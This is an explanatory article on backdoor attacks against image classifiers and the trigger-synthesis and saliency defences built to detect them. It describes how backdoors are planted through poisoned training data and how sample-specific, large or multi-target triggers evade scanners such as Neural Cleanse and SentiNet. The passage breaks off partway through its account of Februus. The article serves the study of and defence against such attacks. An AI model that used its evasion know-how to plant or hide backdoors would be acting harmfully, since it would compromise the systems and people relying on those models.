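# Trigger synthesis and saliency defences against neural network backdoors, and the sample-specific attacks that evade them

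## Backdoored classifiers and the assumption of one trigger for every input

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained or written into a neural network and that stays hidden until an input contains a particular change, called the trigger. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures about as well as a clean one. When a picture contains the trigger, the classifier returns the target label, which the attacker chose in advance, more or less regardless of what the picture shows.

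Two families of defence look for a backdoor's trigger. Trigger synthesis tries to reconstruct it from the model by searching for a small change that makes the model assign the same label to clean images. Saliency analysis looks for the region of an image that determined its label. The first versions of both assumed that one trigger works on every image. Sample-specific attacks deliberately violate this assumption by computing a separate trigger for each image.

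### Planting a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the attack on which most later work builds. In the textbook version, the attacker takes some of the training images, stamps a small white square into the bottom right corner of each, and changes their labels to the target label. Training then runs as usual on the stamped and the untouched images together. If f is the classifier, y the true label of a clean image x, x' a stamped image and c the target label, training minimises

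Σ loss(f(x), y) + Σ loss(f(x'), c)

where the first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the stamped ones. Nothing in this objective is exotic. The square is the one thing the stamped images have in common, and the rest of each image points towards some other label, so the network can lower its error by treating the square as decisive.

The stamping itself has a formula that recurs throughout this literature:

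x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here t is the pattern, an image of the same size as x, and m is the mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplication is pixel by pixel, so a pixel keeps its original value where m is 0 and takes the pattern's value where m is 1. For a white 4×4 square on a 28×28 image of a handwritten digit, the mask holds sixteen ones and 768 zeros, and t is white wherever the mask is 1. The sum of the mask, here 16, is a convenient measure of the trigger's size.

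The white square is a later convention. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels on handwritten digits. On road signs they used stickers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Wang, Yao and colleagues used the white square when they replicated the attack in *Neural Cleanse*, the first trigger-synthesis defence. It covered roughly 1% of each image, and they poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data.

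Two numbers measure whether such an attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. (The usual practice is to leave out images that belong to the target class anyway, since they would count as successes for free.) Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker needs both to be high, because a buyer who measures poor accuracy on ordinary images will reject the model before the backdoor is of any use. Wang and colleagues obtained these figures on four tasks:

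| Task | Attack success rate | Benign accuracy, backdoored model | Benign accuracy, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |
| Faces of public figures (PubFig) | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |

Only the last row shows a loss of accuracy that a careful buyer might notice, and the buyer would need a model without a backdoor for comparison. In the original experiments, too, the loss was small. Gu and colleagues trained ninety backdoored digit classifiers, one for every pairing of a true digit with a false one, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. Their road-sign models classified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign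 near their office and photographed it, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoor can also leave traces inside the network. In the digit classifiers, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that served only to recognise the trigger. The road-sign models had no such filters, but some groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer fired only when the sticker was present.

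A trigger need not be a patch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a faint picture into the whole image:

x' = α·k + (1 − α)·x

with k a cartoon of Hello Kitty, or random noise, and α the strength of the mixture. This blended attack is the stamping formula again, with the mask set to α at every pixel. The attacker can use a low α in the training images, so that nobody who inspects them notices anything, and a higher one later, when the point is to activate the backdoor reliably. In a variant for face recognition, Chen and colleagues blended a pair of purple sunglasses into the training faces at a strength of 0.2 and then tested with the glasses at full strength. With 57 poisoned images, in a dataset of about 600,000, the attack success rate passed 90%.

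That ratio is less alarming than it looks because all 57 images carried the same label. The dataset averaged fewer than 500 images per person, so poisoned images were not rare within the target class. Still, one dishonest employee could slip 57 images into a dataset.

### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only contribute images. Gu and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, either a company that trains the model for a client or a stranger who uploads a finished model for others to download. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call these partial control and full control, and most of the literature fits one or the other.

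Under partial control, the attacker poisons the data and an honest party trains the model. The attacker may or may not control the labels. The trainer has the whole training set, including the poisoned images, and can try to filter it before training. A mislabelled image is fairly easy to spot, which is one reason attackers in this position want to poison few images and make the trigger hard to see.

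Under full control, the attacker trains the model and can change the images, the labels, the loss function and every setting of the training run. The defender is the customer, who never sees the training data. The customer has the finished model, usually a modest set of clean labelled images for checking its accuracy, and, once the model is in use, the inputs it receives. Sometimes the customer can also read the model's weights and internal activations, but sometimes only its outputs. Retraining the model for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of American road signs to recognise Swedish ones, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

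Trigger synthesis and saliency analysis both suit the customer, because neither needs the training data. An honest trainer with a poisoned dataset can also use them after training. For trigger synthesis, Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the model and some correctly labelled clean images. Their search needs no triggered inputs, so it can run before anyone deploys the model. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018), the best-known saliency defence, uses the model and a set of clean test images to examine inputs as they arrive. The defender then sees the trigger, but only when the attacker is already using it.

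### Why a trigger is not just an adversarial perturbation

Neural networks misread altered images even when nobody has tampered with the network. An adversarial perturbation is a small change, computed for the purpose, that makes an honestly trained model give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is the usual reference for the simplest recipe. The method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds to an image x the quantity

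η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where J is the error of a model with weights θ on image x with true label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change makes the error grow, and the recipe moves every pixel a tiny step ε that way. The result looks the same to a person, and GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier of the time, changed its answer.

An adversarial attacker computes a change that an existing model is already vulnerable to, while a backdoor attacker first picks the change, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, and then makes a model that responds to it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to bugs in models that nobody has corrupted.

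Wang and colleagues also say that an adversarial perturbation is made for one image and does nothing on others, while a backdoor trigger works on all of them. The recipe above does depend on x, and the distinction is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed single perturbations that changed the predictions of classifiers without backdoors on most images. They allowed no pixel to change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Across six networks, the perturbations changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of images that had not been used to compute them.

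Those perturbations only had to change the label, which is easier than forcing a particular one. But they show that clean models also have patterns that fool them on many images, so finding such a pattern does not by itself prove that a model has a backdoor. Defenders need some further sign of abnormality, and in trigger synthesis that sign is usually the pattern's size.

### One trigger for every image, or one for each

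A universal trigger is a fixed trigger that the attacker makes once and that works on almost any input. The white square and the blended Hello Kitty are both universal, even though one is a visible patch and the other a faint tint over the whole picture. Blending changes each pixel by α·(k − x), which depends on the image x, but the pattern k and the strength α stay the same. Whether people can see a trigger is a separate matter from whether it is the same for every image, and it helps to distinguish them when a defence fails.

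The attacker computes a sample-specific trigger from the image it will be placed on, so the trigger differs from image to image. Instead of a fixed pattern t, the attacker uses a procedure, typically a second neural network, that takes an image and outputs a pattern for it. A trigger is non-reusable if it is made for one image and fails when moved to another. This is a stronger property than being sample-specific, because triggers can differ between images and still work when swapped.

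Two photographs, one of a dog and one of a truck, are enough to show the difference to a defender. Suppose a classifier has a backdoor that makes it label any image with a white 4×4 square in the corner "airplane". The defender has clean copies of both photographs but has never seen the square. They can search for a single mask and pattern that makes the classifier label both photographs "airplane". In a classifier without a backdoor, this change tends to be large, because it must override both the features that identify the dog and those that identify the truck. In the backdoored classifier, changing sixteen pixels is enough. Wang and colleagues express this as an inequality, in which the smallest change that sends every image to the target label can be no larger than the trigger, which the attacker has good reason to keep small. Using more photographs makes the test more reliable, because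 it rules out changes that worked on the first two by chance but doesn't rule out the square, which works on every image.

The same regularity helps a defender who has only a suspicious input. Suppose the photo of the dog already has the square on it, and the classifier labels it "airplane". The defender can cut out the corner containing the square and paste it onto the photo of the truck. If the classifier then labels the truck "airplane" too, the corner is probably a trigger, because a small piece of an ordinary photograph rarely changes how another is classified. Both approaches assume that the same trigger works on different images.

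An attacker can instead compute a separate trigger from each photograph. The dog and the truck then get different patterns, and the classifier labels each photograph "airplane" when it carries its own pattern. If the triggers are also non-reusable, the classifier still labels the truck "truck" when it carries the dog's pattern, so the transplant test doesn't flag that pattern. The search for a shared change is also no longer guaranteed to work, because a small change still exists for each photograph, but there may be no small change that works for both.

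*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) presents an attack whose trigger varies with the input, and calls the universal trigger the Achilles heel of earlier attacks. The attacker must fully control training. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents another that needs only poisoned data, and argues that trigger synthesis and saliency analysis had succeeded mostly because earlier attacks used the same trigger on every image. Later surveys largely agree. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, notes that designers of backdoor defences mostly had fixed trigger patterns in mind. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that trigger synthesis works well against reusable patches but struggles with triggers that depend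 on the input.

The argument is good, but by itself it only removes a reason to expect these defences to work. It does not show that they must fail, or that varying the trigger is what defeats a defence that does fail. An attacker who varies the trigger often also makes it fainter or spreads it over the whole image, and those changes could cause the failure instead. How well, then, do trigger synthesis and saliency analysis work when the trigger for an image of a dog does not work on an image of a truck?

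## Trigger synthesis: rebuilding the trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse, a scanner that Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, searches for one small change that makes a classifier label different images, such as a dog and a truck, as "airplane". The defender doesn't know the target label, so Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every label the classifier can return. It then compares the results, because a label that needs a far smaller change than the others probably has a backdoor leading to it. Most later scanners follow the same plan but change the search or the comparison.

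### One search for each label

To test a label c, Neural Cleanse takes a set X of clean images and looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

Σ loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·t), c) + λ·|m|

where the sum runs over the images x in X. The expression inside f is the stamping formula, except that the defender now solves for the mask and pattern instead of choosing them. The first term is small when the classifier gives the stamped images the label c. The second is the sum of the mask, |m|, multiplied by a weight λ, and it is small when the stamp covers little of the image. Without the second term, the search could simply paint a whole airplane over every photograph.

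A real sticker either covers a pixel or leaves it alone, but the search allows any mask value between 0 and 1 so that it can use gradient descent. It starts from a random mask and pattern, then repeatedly makes small adjustments at each pixel to lower the total. If the weight λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the stamp stops working, and if it is too low, the mask stays much larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ as the search runs, so that more than 99% of the clean images still flip to c.

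For a backdoored label, the search should end near the attacker's sixteen-pixel square, and for any other label at something much larger.

### Deciding which mask is suspiciously small

No fixed size separates a trigger from an ordinary change, since the sizes depend on the images and the network. Neural Cleanse compares the labels of one model with each other. Suppose that a classifier with ten labels yields masks with these sums:

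12, 40, 55, 60, 70, 75, 80, 90, 100, 120

The median is 72.5. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 60.5, 32.5, 17.5, 12.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 17.5, 27.5 and 47.5, and the median of those distances is 17.5. Statisticians call this second median the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The constant 1.4826 puts the result on the scale of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The label with the mask of 12 scores 60.5 / (1.4826 × 17.5), or 2.33. Neural Cleanse flags labels that have smaller masks than the median and score above 2, so it reports a backdoor targeting this label.

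If the mask of 12 is changed to 45, the median and the median deviation happen to stay the same, but the smallest mask is now 40, which scores only 1.25, so the model passes. The mask of 120 scores 1.83 in both cases, but even a score of 5 would not count against the model, because a very large mask only means that the label is hard to reach.

The test uses medians because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation it is measured against. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the mask of 12 would score just under 2 and would not be flagged. Even with medians, the test is fairly coarse. In this example, a mask has to be smaller than about 20.6 to count as an outlier, so the test would miss a backdoor whose smallest working mask is 25.

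### What the search found in six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their four classifiers with white-square triggers and on two face-recognition models that another team had backdoored with the Trojan Attack. This attack does not require the original training data. The attacker picks some neurons in a trained model, computes a trigger that strongly activates them, and retrains the model so that those neurons lead to the target label.

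All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor on all four tasks when the trigger was a square of randomly coloured pixels instead of a white one. However, it also flagged some labels wrongly. In the YouTube face model, which has 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 besides the target label, and in one of the Trojan Attack models it flagged one. A normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 labels far enough below the median to be flagged, so 23 is not surprising, though the clean YouTube model had none. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms harmless because repairing the extra labels reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

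The rebuilt triggers were all smaller than the real ones:

| Model | Size of the real trigger | Size of the rebuilt trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Attack, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

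Trigger synthesis finds a change that activates the backdoor, but it may not be the change the attacker used. The search penalises size, and a network that has learned to respond to a square may respond to only part of it. In the first four models, the rebuilt trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. Every rebuilt trigger still sent more than 97.5% of images to the target label, slightly better than the originals.

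### Filtering inputs and repairing the model

That difference matters when the defender uses the rebuilt trigger to filter images. Wang and colleagues stamped it on clean images and noted which neurons in the second-to-last layer became much more active. Their filter monitors the top 1% of these neurons and rejects any incoming image that activates them beyond a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the four white-square models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models. In those two models, the neurons most activated by the real trigger and by the rebuilt one overlapped by only 10% to 12%, compared with at least 58% in the other models.

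The defender can also switch those neurons off. In the traffic-sign model, pruning about 30% of the layer's neurons brought the attack success rate close to zero and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. In the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, the same procedure cut the rebuilt trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender who tested the repair with only the rebuilt trigger would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

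Retraining worked better. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training data (all of it for the small public-figures dataset), stamped the rebuilt trigger on a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one more pass, which teaches it to ignore the trigger. The real trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models, and no model lost more than 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. Retraining on clean images alone left the success rate above 93% in the white-square models, so the repair there depended on the rebuilt trigger. In the Trojan Attack models, it removed most or all of the backdoor.

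### When the search settles on the wrong pattern

Depending on where it starts, gradient descent can stop at a minimum that is not the lowest. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) showed this in *ABS* by training a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to label any image with a yellow rectangle "airplane". Neural Cleanse rebuilt something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and returned a shape that looked like a wing in the other 40%. For the label "deer", which had no backdoor, it returned what looked like antlers. Wings and antlers take up similar amounts of an image, so after an unlucky start "airplane" no longer stands out.

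*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) connects this failure to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a clean model on many images. Computing one for a chosen label minimises the same classification loss as Neural Cleanse, so the Neural Cleanse search can find one in any model. In the paper's tests, the search found patterns that worked almost perfectly for classes that nobody had backdoored.

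Part of the trouble is that the stamping formula multiplies the pattern by the mask. Raising t slightly at one pixel changes the stamped pixel by m times as much, while raising m slightly changes it in proportion to t − x. Where the mask is nearly zero, adjusting the pattern has almost no effect, so the search gets little information about which colour belongs there. Without a useful colour, raising the mask has no benefit, and the size penalty keeps pushing the mask down.

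In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues measured the consequences on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier by searching for a change that would make it label airplanes as dogs. Neural Cleanse returned a faint pattern covering 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels, and it worked on 66% of test images. Most of the mask values were below 0.1, but when Tao and colleagues removed the weakest ones until 150 pixels remained, the success rate began to fall quickly.

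Their replacement has no mask. Each pixel gets two numbers, b₁ for brightening and b₂ for darkening, and its value changes by

255·½(tanh(b₁) + 1) − 255·½(tanh(b₂) + 1)

after which the method clips the result to the valid range. The function ½(tanh(b) + 1) is an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0 and flat near 1. A pixel tends to settle on one of the flat parts, where it either stays as it was or changes completely. A single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would have its steepest part at "no change", and the search could not easily rest there. In the airplane-to-dog test, the new method needed 39 pixels and worked on 83% of images.

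This comparison is slightly biased towards the new method, because Tao and colleagues count changed pixels, while Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask, and hundreds of faint changes can have a small sum. But the new method's success rates are also higher. Adding it to one of the best existing scanners, which already classified nearly 90% of models correctly, raised accuracy by two percentage points.

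Other researchers kept the mask and tried to rule out false solutions. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *TABOR* (2019), add four terms to the Neural Cleanse objective:

- a penalty on large masks, and on any pattern left outside the mask;
- a penalty on scattered pixels, which favours one smooth patch;
- the classifier's error on the true label when the masked region is blank;
- the classifier's error on the target label when it sees the trigger alone, with no photograph behind it.

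The term for the blank region guards against a mask that changes the label by covering the dog, since blanking the same pixels would then change the label too. The last term favours patterns that produce the target label on their own, as a trigger should. A convincing wing might also pass that test, so these terms narrow the search but don't guarantee that it finds the backdoor. Each term also adds a weight that the defender has to set.

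ABS, a scanner by Liu and colleagues, looks for backdoors by testing individual neurons inside the network. It runs the model on a clean image, picks one neuron, holds the rest of its layer fixed, and varies that neuron's value while recording the score of every label. Suppose the neuron normally has the value 20, and the score for "airplane" rises sharply when the neuron's value is raised to 70. If the same happens on images of dogs, trucks and frogs, the neuron may be part of a backdoor. For each neuron and label, ABS takes the smallest rise in score over all the images. It then ranks neurons by the gap between the largest and second-largest of these rises. A neuron that responds to an ordinary feature often raises the scores of several labels together and so ranks low.

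ABS then synthesises a trigger by searching for an input pattern that drives the suspicious neuron to the suspicious value. If the pattern also changes how the model classifies other clean images, ABS reports a backdoor. In tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, ABS detected more than 90% of the backdoored models in most settings, using only one clean image per label.

ABS assumes that a single neuron can carry the backdoor, but whether this holds depends on how the attacker trained the model. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) found that ABS recognised backdoors when half of the training images carried the trigger, but missed them when 11% did. The attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time in both cases. The researchers suggest that with fewer poisoned images, the backdoor spreads over many neurons,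 none of which looks unusual alone. This is a serious limitation because 11% is already a lot for an attacker who can only contribute data.

Neural Cleanse also performed poorly in the same tests. Qiu and colleagues used small fixed patches covering 3.5% of the image, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse should find, in four networks on two datasets. The networks had 19 to 152 layers, compared with eight in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign network. In only one of the eight combinations did it separate the backdoored model from the clean one. It flagged both models in two and neither in five. The patterns it rebuilt in the deeper networks looked like objects of the target class.

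Depth may not be the whole explanation. Lukas and Kerschbaum report that Neural Cleanse detected backdoors in their larger models but often failed to rebuild the exact trigger. In smaller models it often missed the backdoor, but rebuilt the trigger accurately when it succeeded. They propose repairing the suspect model with a small set of trusted images, then searching for a pattern that makes the original model misclassify images while the repaired copy still classifies them correctly. The two models should share most of their natural weaknesses, so a pattern that works only on the original is more likely to belong to a backdoor.

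### When no label stands out

Even if the search is perfect, the comparison of mask sizes between labels can still fail, most clearly when a classifier has only two labels. The median of two mask sizes is their average, so both sizes lie equally far from it, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation. As Qiu and colleagues point out, the anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. A two-class model passes even if one mask is a single pixel and the other covers the entire image.

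Large triggers weaken the comparison more gradually. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs and found that detection failed once it grew beyond 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. They attribute the difference to the number of labels, because an ordinary label needs a larger mask when there are more classes to tell apart, and a large trigger still looks small beside it. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, with a deeper network. Neural Cleanse caught every trigger up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. An attacker who doesn't mind a conspicuous trigger can use a larger one, since nobody sees it until the attack begins.

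An attacker can also backdoor several labels, so that their small masks no longer stand out as outliers. On traffic signs, detection became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels were targets. The search still rebuilt a trigger for every label when Wang and colleagues backdoored all 43, and repairing the model with all of those triggers reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A cautious defender could repair the model with the triggers for every label without waiting for the anomaly index to flag any, though this would take more computation.

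Clean models raise the opposite problem, because some classes are easy to reach without any attacker. If one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the glasses can act as a trigger for that person's name. Tao and colleagues call these natural backdoors and found many. In a clean classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they changed 822 of about 50,000 pixels, less than 2% of the image, and the classifier labelled 70% of loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. The pattern had to work only on turtles, which is easier than working on every class. Better optimisation finds smaller triggers in both clean and backdoored models, so it helps a scanner only to the extent that the trigger for the backdoored label shrinks more than those for other labels.

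### Cutting the time and the data

Searching all 1,283 labels of the YouTube model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and searching the larger Trojan Attack models could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that a backdoored label's mask usually becomes small within the first ten or so steps. They therefore stopped all the searches early, kept the 100 labels with the smallest masks, added 100 random labels to estimate the normal spread, and finished only those searches. This cut the YouTube model's search time to 1.3 hours and still found the backdoor.

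Shen, Liu and colleagues developed this idea further in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021). The method is named after a standard problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls between trying K slot machines with unknown payouts and returning to the one that has paid best. In K-arm, each label is a machine and each pull is a short stretch of optimisation. Labels whose masks shrink promisingly get more computing time, but the others still get an occasional turn, so a slow start does not rule out the right label for good. Shen and colleagues tested K-arm on models from TrojAI, a competition funded by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. Tao and colleagues later improved on K-arm by two percentage points.

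A defender may have few clean images, which makes Neural Cleanse less effective. In Liu and colleagues' tests with triggers covering 6% of the image, it detected around 67% of backdoors with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but 20% with one image per class. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the defender has no clean images at all. It first reconstructs substitute images by searching for inputs that the model assigns to each label with high confidence. It then trains a second network, a generator, to produce a trigger for a given label from random noise. The training rewards triggers that send the substitute images to the requested label and penalises those whose total change to the image exceeds a set limit. Finally, *DeepInspect* compares trigger sizes across labels much as Neural Cleanse does, but measures the spread using only the labels whose triggers are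 smaller than the median.

DeepInspect uses one generator for all labels, so it scales well to models with many labels. It was slower than Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits and traffic signs, but 5.3 times faster on a model with 1,000 labels and 9.7 times faster on one with 2,622. Chen, Fu and colleagues used it to separate all five of their backdoored models from the clean ones. On traffic signs, it also found square triggers of every size they tried, while Neural Cleanse missed three, including a 12×12-pixel trigger that it should be able to detect. But Neural Cleanse was limited to the same substitute images in that comparison, and the two methods performed about equally when both had real images. DeepInspect's main advantage is that it doesn't need real images.

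### One mask and pattern for all the images

Neural Cleanse is still a standard test for new attacks. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) hid a dormant backdoor in a pretrained image model that becomes active only after a customer trains the model further on clean data. They tested the attack against Neural Cleanse and several newer methods that also rebuild triggers: DECREE, which scans pretrained models; MARTINI, which retrains a model on what it has rebuilt; and CLIP-Inspector, which is built for one family of image-and-text models. Only CLIP-Inspector dealt with the attack reliably, and only for that family. The trigger was a single faint pattern added to every image, so even a universal trigger can evade these tools.

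The Neural Cleanse objective sums over all the images in X but uses a single mask m and pattern t, so it searches for a universal trigger that flips every image. At each step, the search adds up the adjustments that would help on each image. Adjustments that help on one image and hurt on another tend to cancel out, while those that help on all of them accumulate. With a universal trigger, this leads the search towards the attacker's square, but if each image has its own trigger, there may be no shared adjustments to accumulate.

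The later scanners keep this requirement. TABOR and the method of Tao and colleagues still look for one change that works on a whole set of images, and K-arm only reorders the searches. ABS can look for a photo filter instead of a patch. A filter alters each photograph differently, but ABS must use the same filter on every image, and the suspicious neuron must raise the same label each time. DeepInspect's generator receives a label and random noise but never the image, so it cannot fit the trigger to the photograph.

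Wang and colleagues did test some more complicated backdoors. In one test, they gave a single label nine triggers, white squares in different positions, though each square still worked on every image. Each search found only one trigger, but three rounds of searching and repairing brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. They also trained a digit classifier in which the trigger worked only on images of one digit. To find it, they ran a separate search for each pair of true label and target label, using only images with that true label. This worked, but it multiplies the number of searches by the number of labels.

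Searching for a separate trigger on each image does not test for a backdoor, because the search will find an adversarial perturbation for nearly any photograph and any label, even in a clean model. To catch sample-specific triggers with such a search, a defender needs some other way to distinguish them from adversarial perturbations.

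## Saliency analysis: finding the trigger in the input

Most saliency defences take an image the model has received and look for the part that produced its label, rather than searching through every change that might produce a label. They find it with a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that most influence the model's output. Most compute the map with Grad-CAM.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

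*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for explaining the decisions of convolutional networks, the image classifiers used in most of this research. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid represents one feature the network has learned, such as fur, and each number in it records how strongly that feature appears at one place in the image. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because its features are complex enough to correspond to parts of objects, and the layers after it discard information about position.

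Let y be the network's score for a label (before the network converts its scores to probabilities), and let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature k at position (i, j). Grad-CAM first gives each feature a weight for that label:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

The sum runs over all Z positions in the grid. Each gradient measures how much the score would rise if the feature were slightly stronger at that position, and α_k is their average. The heat map is then

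L(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k(i, j))

where the sum runs over the features.

Take the photograph of a dog with a white square in the corner, which a backdoored classifier labels "airplane". Suppose the last layer has only two features and its grids are 2×2, so each cell covers a quarter of the picture. The dog is mostly in the upper left, and the white square is in the lower right corner. One feature responds to the square and the other to fur:

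| Position | Square feature | Fur feature | Map for "airplane" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Upper right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lower left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Lower right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose that for the label "airplane", the gradients of the square feature are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average to a weight of 0.5, and the fur feature has a weight of −0.2. The lower right cell is then 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2. The upper left cell is 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which Grad-CAM replaces with 0. For the label "dog", with weights of −0.1 for the square and 0.6 for the fur, the map of the same picture covers the dog and leaves out the square.

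Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values from their maps because the regions with those values probably belong to other labels. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered more than the object in question.

The maps take little computation but are coarse. In VGG-16, a common 16-layer network, the last grid is 14×14 for a 224×224-pixel image, so each cell covers a 16×16-pixel block. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the maps locate ordinary objects by drawing a box around the largest region that exceeded 15% of the map's maximum. On ImageNet, the network chose the wrong label for 30.4% of images, and either the label or the box was wrong for 56.5%. So when the label was right, the box was still wrong more than a third of the time.

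### SentiNet: cutting out the region and pasting it elsewhere

Chou and colleagues' SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to find a suspicious region, then tests whether that region can change the labels of other images.

SentiNet first looks for alternative labels. A standard algorithm divides the picture into segments along its edges and patterns, and the classifier labels each segment separately. SentiNet keeps the two labels with the highest confidence that differ from the classifier's original prediction. For the dog with the white square, which the classifier labels "airplane", one of the two should be "dog".

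SentiNet then computes the Grad-CAM map for "airplane" and keeps every position above 15% of the maximum. This region may include part of the dog as well as the square. In a backdoored face-recognition model, the map covered both the trigger and the person's face. SentiNet therefore also computes a map for each rival label and subtracts the regions these maps share with the first, which should leave mostly the square.

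Next, SentiNet cuts out the remaining region, pastes it on a set of clean images, and counts how many of them the model now labels "airplane". A high count is suspicious but not conclusive, because a large cut-out can change a label by covering the object. To check for this, SentiNet fills the same region with an inert pattern, usually random noise, pastes that on the clean images, and records the model's average confidence. If the model remains confident, the region isn't covering much of the object, so the content of the original cut-out must have changed the labels. A trigger should therefore produce both a high count and high average confidence.

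The defender has no examples of the attack from which to learn which scores count as high. SentiNet therefore measures ordinary images in the same way, fits a curve along the edge of their scores, and flags any input that lies too far beyond the curve.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored models and on a clean model attacked with adversarial patches. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous sticker computed to make a clean model misclassify almost any image that contains it.

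| Attack | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan Attack on face recognition | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Flower sticker on stop signs | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Two adversarial patches | 99.2% | 4.8% |
| Printed adversarial patch, filmed beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The detection rates count only the images that fooled the model. Chou and colleagues attribute the poor result on stop signs to that network's coarse heat maps, whose 12×12 grid (the face model's was 16×16) made the cut-outs include more of the surrounding sign. The stop-sign test was also the smallest, with 134 successful attacks and 145 clean images. Only the first two rows involve backdoors, and SentiNet did very well on one and moderately on the other.

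### Februus: removing the region and repainting it

A self-driving car that rejects a suspicious stop sign still has to decide whether to stop. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019) therefore try to recover the correct label. Their method, *Februus*, removes the most influential region from every image without first checking for a trigger, then repaints the gap and gives the result to the classifier.

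Februus finds the region with Grad-CAM, scales the map to a maximum of 1, and covers everything above a threshold with a neutral colour. The defender sets the threshold once per task by finding the largest region that Februus can remove and repaint without losing more than 2% accuracy on clean test images. The thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 0.8.

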